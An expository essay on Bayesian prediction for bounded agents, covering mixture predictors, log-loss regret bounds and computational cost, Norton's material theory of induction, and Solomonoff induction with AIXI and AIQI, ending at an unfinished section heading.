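# Bayesian prediction with domain-specific priors and with fully general inference: when agents with limited computation can forecast well

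## Bayesian prediction and what it costs to compute

Bayesian prediction combines the forecasts of several competing hypotheses. The forecaster gives each hypothesis a weight before seeing the data, adjusts the weights as outcomes come in, and predicts with the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. The idea became public in December 1763, when Richard Price read an essay by the late Thomas Bayes to the Royal Society in London (Martin, Frazier and Robert, *Computing Bayes*, 2022).

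Bayesian prediction does not specify which hypotheses to include. A forecaster can use a handful that suit one kind of event, or try to cover every pattern that a computer could generate. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about which choice makes sense for a bounded agent, meaning one with limited time, memory and data. Understanding their disagreement requires knowing what Bayesian prediction guarantees and where its computational demands come from, and a small example with coins shows most of both.

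### Three coins and ten tosses

A box holds three coins, which land heads with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Someone draws a coin without showing which, tosses it ten times and gets eight heads. How likely is heads on the next toss?

Each coin is a hypothesis. Its weight before the tosses is its prior probability, or prior for short (the same word also serves for the whole set of weighted hypotheses). Here every coin gets one third. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observed data. For the 0.8 coin and one particular sequence with eight heads and two tails, that is 0.8 multiplied by itself eight times, then by 0.2 twice, or about 0.0067. Bayes' rule combines the two numbers into the posterior, the weight of the hypothesis after the data:

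P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

The denominator, which statisticians call the evidence or marginal likelihood, is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses. It is about 0.00256 here, and dividing by it makes the posterior weights add up to one.

| Heads probability of the coin | Prior | Likelihood of the ten tosses | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
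| 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.0000016 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.00098 | 0.127 |
| 0.8 | 1/3 | 0.0067 | 0.873 |

The forecast for the next toss is the average of the three coins' heads probabilities, weighted by their posterior probabilities: 0.0002 × 0.2 + 0.127 × 0.5 + 0.873 × 0.8, which is about 0.76. This average is the posterior predictive distribution. A forecaster who used only the most probable coin would answer 0.8, ignoring the roughly one in eight chance that the coin is fair.

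The forecaster could also have updated the weights after each toss. Before any data, the average forecast is 0.5. After a single head, the weights move to 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, and the forecast rises to 0.62. After ten tosses, the weights are the same as those in the table, whatever the order of heads and tails. A mixture predictor works this way, averaging the hypotheses' forecasts and then reweighting the hypotheses by Bayes' rule after each outcome.

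### Log loss and regret

Forecasters can be compared by their log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability they assigned to the actual outcome. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. Assigning the actual outcome a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit, 0.8 gives 0.32 bits, and 0.2 gives 2.32 bits. The loss is infinite if a forecaster assigns zero probability to something that then happens. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares this to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer play.

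Log loss depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. In MacKay's imaginary football match, which Brazil wins, a forecaster who gave Brazil 55% therefore beats one who gave it 50%. The older Brier score, based on squared errors, ranks the two the other way round because it also depends on how they divided the remaining probability between a draw and a loss. Log loss is also strictly proper, which means that forecasters minimise their expected loss if and only if they state the probabilities they believe (Waghmare and Ziegel, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, 2025).

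A predictor's total log loss on a sequence equals minus the log of the probability it gave to the whole sequence. This is because the probability of the sequence is the product of the probabilities of each outcome given the earlier ones, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The mixture of three coins gave the ten tosses a probability of 0.00256, for a total loss of 8.61 bits. The total loss would have been 7.22 bits using the 0.8 coin alone, exactly 10 using the fair coin and 19.22 using the 0.2 coin.

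Regret is a predictor's total loss minus the total loss of another predictor. The mixture's regret against the 0.8 coin is 8.61 − 7.22 = 1.39 bits, which is the extra loss from not knowing at the start which coin would do best.

### A bound that holds on every sequence

This loss has an upper bound. To prove it, let M(x) be the probability that the mixture assigns to a sequence x, P(x) the probability that one chosen hypothesis assigns to x, and w that hypothesis's prior weight.

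1. M(x) ≥ w × P(x)
2. −log M(x) ≤ −log w − log P(x)
3. [−log M(x)] − [−log P(x)] ≤ −log w

Line 1 holds because M(x) is a sum of such products, one for each hypothesis, and none is negative. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality and gives line 2. Line 3 moves one term across so that the left side is the regret. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) and *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) give the argument in essentially this form. With three equally weighted coins, the upper bound is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and the actual regret is 1.39 bits.

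The proof makes no assumption about where the sequence came from. The ceiling stays at 1.58 bits whether the coin's real heads probability is 0.65 or an opponent who knows the predictor chooses each outcome to make its forecasts fail. The hypotheses can therefore be treated as experts, without assuming that any of them is true. *Competing with Gaussian linear experts* (2009) describes an algorithm for combining experts' forecasts that is virtually Bayes' rule, except that the experts need not follow any fixed strategy. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), likewise treats the posterior as the degree of trust in each expert.

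The bound limits the mixture's loss only relative to the best hypothesis in its set, so the forecasts can still be poor if every hypothesis is poor. Suppose a thousand tosses alternate between heads and tails. The best of the three coins is now the fair one, which loses 1,000 bits, and the mixture loses about 1,001.6. The mixture's regret is within the bound, but its forecasts are useless, since a predictor with the alternation rule would lose 1 bit on the first toss and nothing afterwards.

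An obvious remedy is to add more hypotheses, which raises the bound slowly. It is about 10 bits for a thousand equally weighted hypotheses and about 20 for a million, since each doubling adds one bit. A continuous family, such as coins with every heads probability between 0 and 1, needs a different bound because no single value has positive weight. Hutter (2007) shows in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that, for well-behaved families that contain the true source, the expected regret against that source grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes, rather than staying below a constant.

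### Where the computing cost arises

Doubling the number of hypotheses adds one bit to the ceiling but doubles the work, because a plain mixture predictor has to update every weight after every outcome. With three coins, this takes three multiplications per toss, and with a million coins it takes a million. Combining yes-or-no features quickly produces that many hypotheses, since 20 features allow 1,048,576 combinations and 30 allow more than a billion.

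Running a hypothesis may take far more computation than updating its weight. A coin model gives its forecast immediately, but a hypothesis about next week's weather may be a simulation that occupies a large computer for hours, and the forecaster must run it for every setting under consideration. If the hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs, as they are for the universal prior, some of them never finish.

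Bayesian prediction usually takes the most computation when the model includes unobserved variables. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, consider measurements that fall into K clusters, where the statistician knows neither the centres of the clusters nor which measurements belong to each. The probability of the data is then a sum over every possible assignment of measurements to clusters. Each term is easy to compute, but n measurements have Kⁿ assignments, so three clusters and 100 measurements give about 5 × 10⁴⁷ terms. The genetic model in *Annotation-Informed Block-Sparse Bayesian Modeling for cis-Expression Prediction* (2026) sums over every possible set of active variants in a block of k variants. There are 2ᵏ such sets, and direct summation becomes impractical at around k = 20.

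Some sums with many terms can still be computed quickly because their structure allows a shortcut. *An Exact Marginal Likelihood for Inference under Careless Responding* (2026) concerns data in which some responses are careless and nobody knows which. Direct summation goes through every combination of careful and careless counts across the answer categories. With ten answers in each of ten categories, that is 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion terms. Dynamic programming adds one category at a time and stores the running totals, which gives the same sum in on the order of 11,000 steps.

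Genewein and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias changes at unknown times. The number of ways to divide n tosses into segments grows exponentially with n. An algorithm called partition tree weighting averages over exponentially many of these segmentations, yet it adds an overhead of only order log n to the computation needed to predict a coin whose bias never changes. Its prior gives probability one half to a change at the midpoint of the sequence and applies the same rule recursively to each half, so results for short stretches can be reused for longer ones. Another method they use covers every possible segmentation, and its running time grows with n². Partition tree weighting is faster because its prior excludes most segmentations and puts more weight on changes at halfway points, whether or not the real changes fall there.

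Some questions about a posterior take much more computation than others, as Bayes himself found. His essay treated a coin-like process with every success probability from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. Forecasting is easy here despite the infinitely many hypotheses, because the posterior has an exact formula that depends only on the counts of successes and failures. After eight heads in ten tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is 9/12, or 0.75. But Bayes wanted the probability that the unknown value lies between two given limits. Martin and colleagues relate that he could calculate this exactly only when successes or failures were few, and otherwise had to settle for upper and lower bounds.

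Where no shortcut exists, statisticians approximate the posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods draw random samples from it and, given enough time, can get arbitrarily close to the exact answer. Variational inference searches a simpler family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. According to Blei and colleagues, it is usually faster but lacks the same guarantee and tends to understate the posterior's spread. They also cite several studies in which this did not make its forecasts worse, so an agent that only wants predictions may be able to use a rougher posterior than one that wants to know which hypothesis is right.

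### Short records and short lead times

The claim that a bounded agent can forecast well "over short horizons" is ambiguous, because it can refer to the data record (the number of outcomes observed so far) or to the lead time (how far ahead of the latest observation the forecast reaches). Both are short when a doctor predicts a new patient's fourth reading from the first three. An astronomer who uses centuries of observations to predict an eclipse in 2100 has a long record and a long lead time.

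The prior matters more when the record is short. Suppose a second forecaster thinks trick coins are rare, and gives the fair coin a prior weight of 0.9 and each of the others 0.05. After eight heads in ten tosses, this forecaster's probability for another head is 0.58, compared with 0.76 for the forecaster with equal weights. After 80 heads in 100 tosses, both give 0.80. The prior also matters more to the regret bound when the record is short. For a hypothesis with a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the bound is 100 bits, which is negligible when spread over a million tosses. Over ten tosses the bound is useless, because a forecaster who answers 0.5 every time loses only 10 bits.

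Lead time hardly matters if the coin stays the same. Given the ten tosses, the forecast for the thousandth toss from now is still 0.76. Now suppose that from here on, before each toss, there is a 1% chance that someone replaces the coin with a random pick from three coins like those in the box. The forecast for the next toss remains 0.76, but it falls to 0.60 for the hundredth toss ahead and back to 0.50 for the five-hundredth. A forecaster whose prior left out such replacements would predict the next toss almost as well but would be badly overconfident about the distant ones.

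Regret is summed over forecasts of the next outcome, each made after seeing all the earlier ones, so low regret is evidence of skill at short lead times. Hutter shows that, if the true source is among the hypotheses, a mixture's forecasts several steps ahead also approach the true probabilities as the record grows.

### What the disagreement is about

Theorists agree on the mathematics so far but disagree about which hypotheses belong in the prior of an agent that cannot compute everything. On what Sterkenburg calls the Bayesian establishment view, a prior expresses assumptions that fit some circumstances and fail in others, and no prior is universal. Someone who accepts this can reasonably give a bounded agent a small domain-specific prior, restricted to hypotheses that suit a particular kind of event, and expect good forecasts from it, at least over short horizons. Hutter instead defends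 a single class of hypotheses for all problems of induction, with more weight on the simpler ones, so that a rational agent could in principle learn any computable pattern. Nobody can compute the resulting predictor exactly, and its defenders offer it as an ideal to approximate. The essay *Against strong bayesianism* questions how much such ideals guide actual reasoning, because people rely so heavily on intuition to apply them. A third group of theorists prefers standards designed for limited reasoners from the start.

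## The view that predictions need assumptions fitted to their domain

The two forecasters in the coin example saw the same tosses but disagreed about the next one because they started from different priors. Subjective Bayesians hold that neither made a mistake. On their view, which Sterkenburg traces to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, rationality requires degrees of belief to obey the rules of probability and change by Bayes' rule, but it does not require any particular starting prior. A forecast is therefore justified only given the prior, and nothing justifies the prior in any absolute sense.

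As the philosopher Colin Howson argued in 2000, no prior can suit all circumstances. Ten coin tosses, for example, can produce 1,024 different sequences, and a forecaster who wants to assume nothing might give each the same probability. This makes every toss independent of the earlier ones, so the forecast for the next toss stays at 0.5 even after a thousand heads in a row. To learn from the tosses, a forecaster has to give some sequences more probability beforehand, which leaves less for the others because probabilities add up to one. The mixture of three equally likely coins beat a constant forecast of 0.5 on the sequence with eight heads, but on a sequence with five heads and five tails its loss is 11.3 bits, compared with 10 for the constant forecast.

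Not all Bayesians would describe their position this way. Simon Huttegger, unlike Howson, treats updating by Bayes' rule as a core principle. Sterkenburg notes that de Canson (2025) criticises both the historical pedigree of the conditional justification and its success. This justification is weak, because any forecast follows correctly from some prior. A gambler who expects black after a long run of red can find a prior that supports the bet. The probability calculus alone gives no way to distinguish good priors from bad ones, so defenders of domain-specific priors turn to what people know about the domain.

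### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, establish a similar limit in machine learning. They concern supervised learning, where a learner sees labelled examples and has to label new ones. Suppose an island has four kinds of berry, A, B, C and D, each either edible or poisonous, so there are 16 possible labellings. A forager has tested A and B and found both edible, which leaves four possibilities for C and D. The forager could expect more of the same and guess that C and D are edible, or expect the opposite and guess that they are poisonous.

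| True labels of C and D | Correct guesses, "more of the same" | Correct guesses, "the opposite" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both edible | 2 | 0 |
| C edible, D poisonous | 1 | 1 |
| C poisonous, D edible | 1 | 1 |
| Both poisonous | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Every other rule also averages one correct guess out of two, since any guess about a berry is right in exactly two of the four cases. This is true whatever the tests of A and B showed, so no rule for the untested berries beats tossing a coin when averaged over all 16 labellings. The same argument works for any number of berries.

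The average counts all 16 labellings equally, which is equivalent to adopting the prior of the forecaster who gave every sequence of tosses the same probability. Under that prior, tested berries carry no information about untested ones, and the theorems prove that nobody can learn. They don't establish whether the world is like that, so they don't show that all learning algorithms are equally good or equally unjustified.

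In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the sceptical conclusion comes from treating learning algorithms as functions of data alone. Many standard algorithms, they argue, also need a model, representing a bias, each time someone applies them. The forager might know that the four berries belong to one botanical family whose members are either all edible or all poisonous. This model rules out 14 of the 16 labellings, so testing one berry shows whether the other three are edible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it is reasonable to demand that such an algorithm perform as well as possible relative to whatever model its user chooses. The theorems exclude a universal algorithm that works from data alone.

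*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) applies this distinction to empirical risk minimisation, a method that picks the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the data from a set chosen by the user (the model). Learning theory can justify the method relative to the model, provided the model has the right form, much as a Bayesian method can be justified relative to its prior. The theory cannot justify the model absolutely, since every model works badly in some situations. Sterkenburg points out that this limit no longer holds under sufficiently weak definitions of learning.

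### Bismuth and wax

A forecaster still needs to know where to get the assumptions. The philosopher of science John Norton argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) that they come from facts about the domain, and that no general rule of induction underlies those facts.

Norton starts with two inferences. The first is that all samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C because some do. The second is that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. Both go from "some As are B" to "all As are B", but the first is much stronger. Chemistry textbooks give melting points for elements based on measurements of a few samples, whereas nobody should trust the inference about wax.

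A theorist who wants one rule for both cases has to add a condition that admits bismuth and excludes wax. Suppose the condition is that the As must be uniform. Samples of bismuth differ in shape and location, so the theorist has to specify which properties must be uniform. That requires facts from chemistry, and a rule that depends on those facts no longer covers every subject. If the theorist doesn't specify the properties, "uniform" means only "of the sort for which the inference works", which is circular.

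Norton therefore gives up the universal rule. The bismuth inference is good because samples of a chemical element generally agree in their physical properties. There are exceptions, such as sulphur, which has several forms with different melting points, so the conclusion is only very likely. No such fact holds for wax, because "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton calls the fact that licenses an inference its material postulate. The fact licenses the inference even if the scientist is unaware of it, just as people can reason validly without knowing the names of logical rules. Norton's slogan is "all induction is local", because such facts hold only in particular domains.

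A Bayesian can express much of this with priors. Someone who knows about elements might give a probability of 0.95 to the hypothesis that all samples of bismuth melt at the same temperature. After one sample melts at 271°C, the probability that the next will do so is also roughly 0.95. If they give the same hypothesis about wax a probability of 0.05, one measurement is little help in predicting the melting point of the next sample. One observation is enough for bismuth because most of the evidence behind the prediction comes from generations of earlier chemistry.

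Background knowledge also determines which properties of an observation to generalise. *Author's responses* (Norton, 2020) gives the example of Marie Curie, who inferred from a tiny sample of radium chloride that all radium chloride forms crystals like those of barium chloride. The sample was also in Paris, and Curie had prepared it, but neither property would generalise to other samples. Crystallographers had needed over a century to work out which properties do.

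Norton's main argument for the theory is that no rule of induction can be both universal and useful. John Stuart Mill proposed that the course of nature is uniform, which is too vague to justify any inference, since nature is uniform in only a few special respects. Bertrand Russell proposed more definite postulates, one of which was that things cannot act on each other at a distance. If all induction depended on that postulate, nobody could learn from experience in a universe where things do act at a distance.

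The same trade-off affects the rule that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits. When a straight line and a quadratic curve fit the points on a graph about equally well, most people choose the line. But whether a law appears as a straight line depends on which variables are plotted. Scientists who study growth try exponential curves first, and those who study cycles try sines and cosines, even though these functions have infinitely many terms when written as polynomials. Norton concludes that a sound appeal to simplicity is an indirect appeal to facts about the domain.

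Domain-specific postulates are also easier to check. It is hard to say how reliable "some, therefore all" is in general, but chemists can investigate whether samples of a substance are alike and revise the postulate if they are not. On Norton's account, learning more facts improves people's inferences as well as adding to their evidence, which would explain why scientists spend so little time inventing new rules of induction.

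### Where Norton parts from the Bayesians

A subjective Bayesian could accept most of this and put the local facts into the prior. Norton objects that Bayes' rule is itself a universal template, and a rather weak one. Suppose someone gives a probability of one half to the hypothesis that all swans are white, and then sees a white swan. The probability rises to 0.67 if they assume that half of swans would be white were the hypothesis false, but only to 0.503 if they assume that 99% would be. The calculus gives no answer without these numbers, which have to come from facts about swans. Norton describes each set of numbers as a small inductive logic for one domain.

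Norton accepts that probabilities are immensely useful in many contexts but objects to treating them as the default, and argues that a forecaster has to show in each case that the facts support their use. *There Are No Universal Rules for Induction* (Norton, 2010) describes a case where the facts do not support it. A small mass rests at the top of a frictionless dome of a particular shape. Newton's equations allow the mass to stay there forever or to start sliding, undisturbed, at any moment and in any direction, and they assign no probabilities to these possibilities.

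How likely is the mass to move within one unit of time? The obvious model is the law of radioactive decay, since how long the mass has already rested makes no difference to what it does next. Under that law, the probability of movement within a time T is

P(T) = 1 − exp(−T/τ)

where τ is a time constant. With τ = 0.1 the mass will almost certainly move within one unit of time. With τ = 1 the probability is 0.63, and with τ = 10 it is about 0.10. Physics provides the constant for a radioactive atom but not for the dome, so a forecaster who chooses one is adding a physical property that the dome does not have. Norton argues that the facts support only three verdicts here: necessary, possible and impossible.

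A subjective Bayesian may reply that the chosen τ is only an opinion, which evidence will correct. Norton denies that evidence can correct it, because if Newton's equations are the whole truth about the dome, records of earlier slides don't help predict the next one, just as records of earlier spins don't help a gambler at a fair roulette wheel.

Richard Dawid used the dome to argue against Norton in 2015. If the mass rested for 16.8 seconds and then slid off along the same path in each of 20,000 trials, most people would expect the same on the next trial, although nothing in the physics justifies this. Norton answers that such a record should make people doubt that the physics is complete, and that anyone who still has no doubts should not expect the pattern to continue. The comparison with roulette does not quite support the second part of this answer, because the physics of a fair wheel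 gives the spins definite and independent probabilities, while the physics of the dome gives none.

A defender of the material theory could also find a suitable fact by counting. If the trials form a finite population, at least 99.5% of possible sets of 20,000 trials match the whole population to within one percentage point. The observed set is therefore probably representative, and nearly all trials should last 16.8 seconds. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton reports that William Peden has proposed adding an argument of this type to the material theory, but fears that it would create more problems than it solves. The argument fits the theory poorly because the arithmetic holds for any large finite population, so it looks more like a universal rule than a fact about domes. It also fails if the observed trials are a biased selection, and past trials include none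 from the future.

A Bayesian handles Dawid's case more easily. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that the delay is always the same, and otherwise gives any particular delay, to the nearest tenth of a second, a probability of at most 1%. Each repeat of the first delay then multiplies the odds on a fixed delay by at least 100, and by the sixth trial they are at least ten thousand to one. Norton would object that the physics gives no reason to include this hypothesis. But leaving it out would make the forecasts much worse, so the example favours a prior that includes somewhat more hypotheses than the known facts support.

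### Whether the facts need a universal rule after all

People had to learn the material postulates somehow. Worrall (2010), in *For Universal Rules, Against Induction*, argues that good local inductions involve general principles, which themselves need support. The postulate about elements, for example, covers samples that nobody has melted. If a further fact supports it, that fact needs support too, and so on. Norton had suggested in 2003 that such chains might end in "brute facts of experience". Worrall replied that brute facts are presumably about single cases, so someone must still have moved from single cases to a general claim. Thomas Kelly pressed the same point by asking about the very first induction, since a person who knows only particular observations and their logical consequences has nothing that could serve as a material postulate.

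Norton acknowledges that this objection needed a better answer. In the later version of the theory, scientists can provisionally adopt a material postulate, even if it is more general than anything they yet know, but they must then find independent support for it or give up the inference. As a science matures, its results come to support one another in many directions. For example, astronomers fit an ellipse to the observed positions of Venus because Newton's inverse-square law implies elliptical orbits. The ellipses in turn support the law, since a force that weakened at a different rate would make the orbits slowly rotate. According to Skeels's *A Tale of Two Nortons*, Norton compares this structure to an arch, whose stones hold each other up, rather than a tower, where each layer rests on the one below.

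Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn argue that the supporting facts must become more and more general until the support is circular. Norton answers that they constructed this sequence themselves, and that support in actual science doesn't follow an order of generality. Physicists, for instance, came to accept the conservation of energy through separate results in mechanics, heat, chemistry and electricity.

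Norton admits that the resulting structure contains circles, but considers a circle harmful only if it produces a contradiction or leaves the answer undetermined. A universal rule that justifies itself fails this test because bad rules can justify themselves too, as when a fortune-teller consults a crystal ball to find out whether crystal balls are reliable (an example Norton borrows from Wesley Salmon). In science, according to Norton, further evidence removes contradictions and eventually favours one of the competing theories.

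Skeels raises a different difficulty. If a fact licenses an inference whether or not anyone knows it, defenders of universal rules can say that facts license their rules too, and the theory doesn't help people decide which inferences to make. If people have to know the fact, the regress returns. Skeels grants that beliefs may justify each other in a circle, but sees no argument that rules of inference can. Norton replies that the theory answers two separate questions, what makes an inference good (a true fact) and how people find out that it is good (by establishing that fact). Norton also welcomes defenders of universal rules who appeal to local facts, because he sees them as having accepted the theory.

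Norton's answer deals with the regress as Worrall and Kelly presented it, because they assumed that scientists need a secure postulate before they can infer anything, but it does not show that the whole structure deserves belief. Nelson Goodman's word "grue" applies to things that are green if examined before some future time T, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Someone could rewrite the rest of science in the same way, so that its claims fit all past observations and support each other just as well, but predict something different after T. No evidence from before T favors either version, and this is the kind of indeterminacy that Norton counts as harmful. The material theory can therefore justify a forecast to someone who already accepts most of science, but not to someone who doubts all of it at once. A subjective Bayesian justification that is conditional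 on a prior has much the same limit.

Most forecasters accept most of science, and in a well-studied domain they can take their assumptions from earlier work. In a new domain they have to guess at the material postulates and test the guesses as data come in. Norton's theory requires this testing but does not provide a list of hypotheses to start from.

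## The view that an agent should be able to learn any computable pattern

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed that forecasters in any domain, however new, could start from a list of hypotheses containing every pattern that a computer program can generate. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that Solomonoff's method, which combines this list with Bayes' rule, formalises the best possible inductive inference.

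### Programs as hypotheses

The method starts from a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. Programs and data are both strings of 0s and 1s. A weather record, for instance, can use 1 for a rainy day and 0 for a dry one. Each program is a hypothesis that the data will match its output.

To see where the prior comes from, imagine writing a program by tossing a fair coin for every bit. A particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and each extra bit halves the probability. The universal prior gives a string of data x the probability that a program written in this way prints an output beginning with x:

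M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over the programs p whose output begins with x

The sum leaves out programs that only add useless bits to the end of another program in the sum. To forecast the next symbol, the predictor drops every program whose output contradicts the data and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' forecasts. Suppose the data so far are 010101 and only three programs fit them, with lengths chosen for illustration.

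| Program | Length | Relative weight | Next symbol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Print 01 for ever | 10 bits | 16 | 0 |
| Print 01 three times, then 0s for ever | 14 bits | 1 | 0 |
| Print 01 three times, then 1s for ever | 14 bits | 1 | 1 |

The forecast gives 0 a probability of 17/18, or about 0.94. If a 0 appears, the third program is ruled out. The full sum also includes programs that follow the pattern for more steps before departing from it, but these are usually longer because they have to specify when to depart.

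Rathmanner and Hutter show that the preference for short programs follows from treating all programs alike. Suppose every 20-bit string is equally likely. A 10-bit program does the same thing whatever 10 bits follow it, so 1,024 of the strings are equivalent to it. Only 32 are equivalent to any given 15-bit program, which therefore gets 1/32 as much weight as the 10-bit program.

Hutter points out that the no-free-lunch theorems don't apply to this prior, because they assume that probability is spread evenly over data. This prior spreads it evenly over programs, which makes regular data far more likely than irregular data. Learning is then possible, but only on the assumption that the world is more likely to be simple than complicated.

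Any prior over all programs must eventually favour shorter ones. Probabilities add up to one, so at most 1,000 programs can each have a probability of 0.001 or more, and every program beyond some length must have less. But this argument does not determine how fast the probabilities must fall, and a forecaster could still prefer million-bit programs to ten-bit ones.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the guarantee

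Many sources of data involve chance. The programs above print fixed strings, but a mixture of them can still give probabilistic forecasts. Suppose someone knows that one door hides a cat and another a dog, and thinks the cat is 60% likely to be behind the first. Their forecast gives 60% weight to one definite arrangement and 40% to the other. Up to a constant factor, the universal prior is also equivalent to a mixture of computable sources of every kind, including random ones such as biased coins.

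The weight of each source in this form depends on its Kolmogorov complexity. For a string, this is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a short program can print it. The results of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list itself. For a source μ, the complexity K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities, and the source's prior weight is 2^(−K(μ)). The exact lengths depend on which machine runs the programs.

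The guarantee follows from the bound for the three coins, where a mixture's regret against a hypothesis with weight w was at most −log₂ w. Here −log₂ w is K(μ), so the total regret against any computable source is at most about the length in bits of its shortest program, however long the record becomes.

Suppose a deterministic source has a 1,000-bit program. A forecaster who knew the program would lose nothing, so the universal predictor loses at most about 1,000 bits in total. It loses at least one bit each time it gives the actual outcome a probability of one half or less, so this can happen only about 1,000 times, even in an endless sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter mention a sequence made of every 74th binary digit of π, in which people would find it very hard to see any pattern. A short program generates this sequence, so the universal predictor would soon get nearly every digit right.

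If the source is random, the forecasts approach its true probabilities. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected squared differences between the two sum to at most about K(μ) × ln 2 over all time. For a 1,000-bit source this is 693, so on average at most about 69,000 forecasts can miss the true probability by more than 0.1.

No method could improve much on this for binary data. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, explain that a predictor can learn only one bit about its source from each binary outcome. For any rule that guesses the next symbol, there is a string of 1,000 symbols on which every guess is wrong, and a program of little more than 1,000 bits can output it.

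Good forecasts also lead to good decisions. Hutter (2001), in *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction*, considers someone who chooses each day between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella costs 0.3 on a sunny day and 0.1 on a rainy one, while sunglasses cost nothing in sunshine and 1 in rain, so the umbrella is better whenever the probability of rain exceeds 25%. Let L be the expected total loss of someone who knows the true probabilities, and let H be K(μ) × ln 2. Someone who relies on the universal predictor loses at most this much more:

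H + √(4LH + H²)

For a 100-bit source, the extra loss is at most about 17% of L when L is 10,000 and about 1.7% when L is a million.

### Hutter's claim to have settled the choice of prior

Subjective Bayesians let the forecaster choose the prior. Hutter argues in the 2007 paper that Solomonoff's theory determines the prior, and that the theory succeeds where older attempts to find an objective prior fail.

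One older approach treats all possibilities as equally likely, but its results depend on how the possibilities are described. If every heads probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a coin has a 25% chance of having a heads probability below 0.25. If every value of the square root of the heads probability is equally likely instead, that chance is 50%, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. The universal prior changes only by a constant factor under such redescriptions, since a short program can translate one description into the other.

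Equal treatment also makes general laws impossible to confirm. Suppose every proportion of black ravens is equally likely beforehand, and an observer sees 1,000 ravens, all black. The next raven is then black with probability 0.999, but the probability that the next 1,000 are all black is only 0.50. The probability that all ravens in an infinite population are black stays at zero however many black ravens the observer sees, because no single proportion had any prior weight. If the observer had put half the prior weight on exactly 100%, the probability of the law would now be 0.999. The universal prior gives positive weight to every computable proportion, and more to simple ones such as 0, one half and 1.

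Hutter also applies the universal prior to theories proposed after the evidence for them was known. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit departed from Newton's predictions long before Einstein's general relativity explained it. A Bayesian who had not included general relativity among the hypotheses must decide afterwards what prior it should have had. The universal prior already includes the theory, with a weight that depends only on its complexity. It also penalises theories built by copying in the data, because such theories are as long as the data they copy.

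The universal predictor's hypotheses include every mixture predictor that a program can compute, including those that use domain-specific priors. If such a predictor takes 200 bits to program, the universal predictor's total log loss will be at most about 200 bits higher than that predictor's on any sequence, whether or not the true source is computable. On a long enough record, the universal predictor can therefore do little worse than any of these predictors, and it may do much better.

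The prior also behaves oddly after a run of n 1s, giving a higher probability that the next symbol is 0 when n has a short description. Someone who has seen 1,000,000 sunrises should therefore be slightly less confident of the next one than someone who has seen 982,093. Hutter replies that some processes do change at simple numbers (programmers expected trouble on 1 January 2000), that the total of these probabilities is small, and that people seldom know the exact length of the record. These points make the effect harmless in most cases, but few people unfamiliar with the theory would assume that sunrises work this way.

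### From predicting to acting

Hutter extended the theory to agents whose actions affect what they observe. The resulting ideal agent, AIXI, takes an action, receives an observation and a reward, and repeats. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define it in two steps. The first is to mix all the environments ν in the agent's set, weighted by their prior weights w(ν):

ξ(observations and rewards | actions) = sum of w(ν) × ν(observations and rewards | actions)

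The second is to choose the action with the highest expected total reward in this mixture, discounting later rewards. AIXI weights environments by the universal prior, which favors simpler ones.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward when averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Another agent may still do better in any particular environment. Hutter and Shane Legg, who co-wrote the report, had earlier proposed this weighted average as a measure of machine intelligence, which makes AIXI the most intelligent agent possible by definition.

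Acting is harder than predicting because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Suppose an agent must guess a secret 20-bit string and is told only whether each guess is right. A predictor that saw the string once would know it, but the agent may need about a million guesses. Chernov and colleagues note that the bound on errors in such cases can rise from K(μ) to 2^K(μ).

AIXI stops exploring once it is confident enough about its environment, even though an untried action might have been better. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 proof that no deterministic agent, AIXI included, eventually comes close to the best available reward in every environment. Their own agent, AIQI, occasionally acts at random, so the proof does not apply to it. AIQI predicts the total reward that will follow each possible action, without modelling the environment, and usually picks the action with the highest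 prediction. They prove that its expected reward eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best available if its hypotheses include the truth about its own future rewards. The comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so it ignores any irreversible damage from earlier experiments.

### Why artificial agents might need to be general

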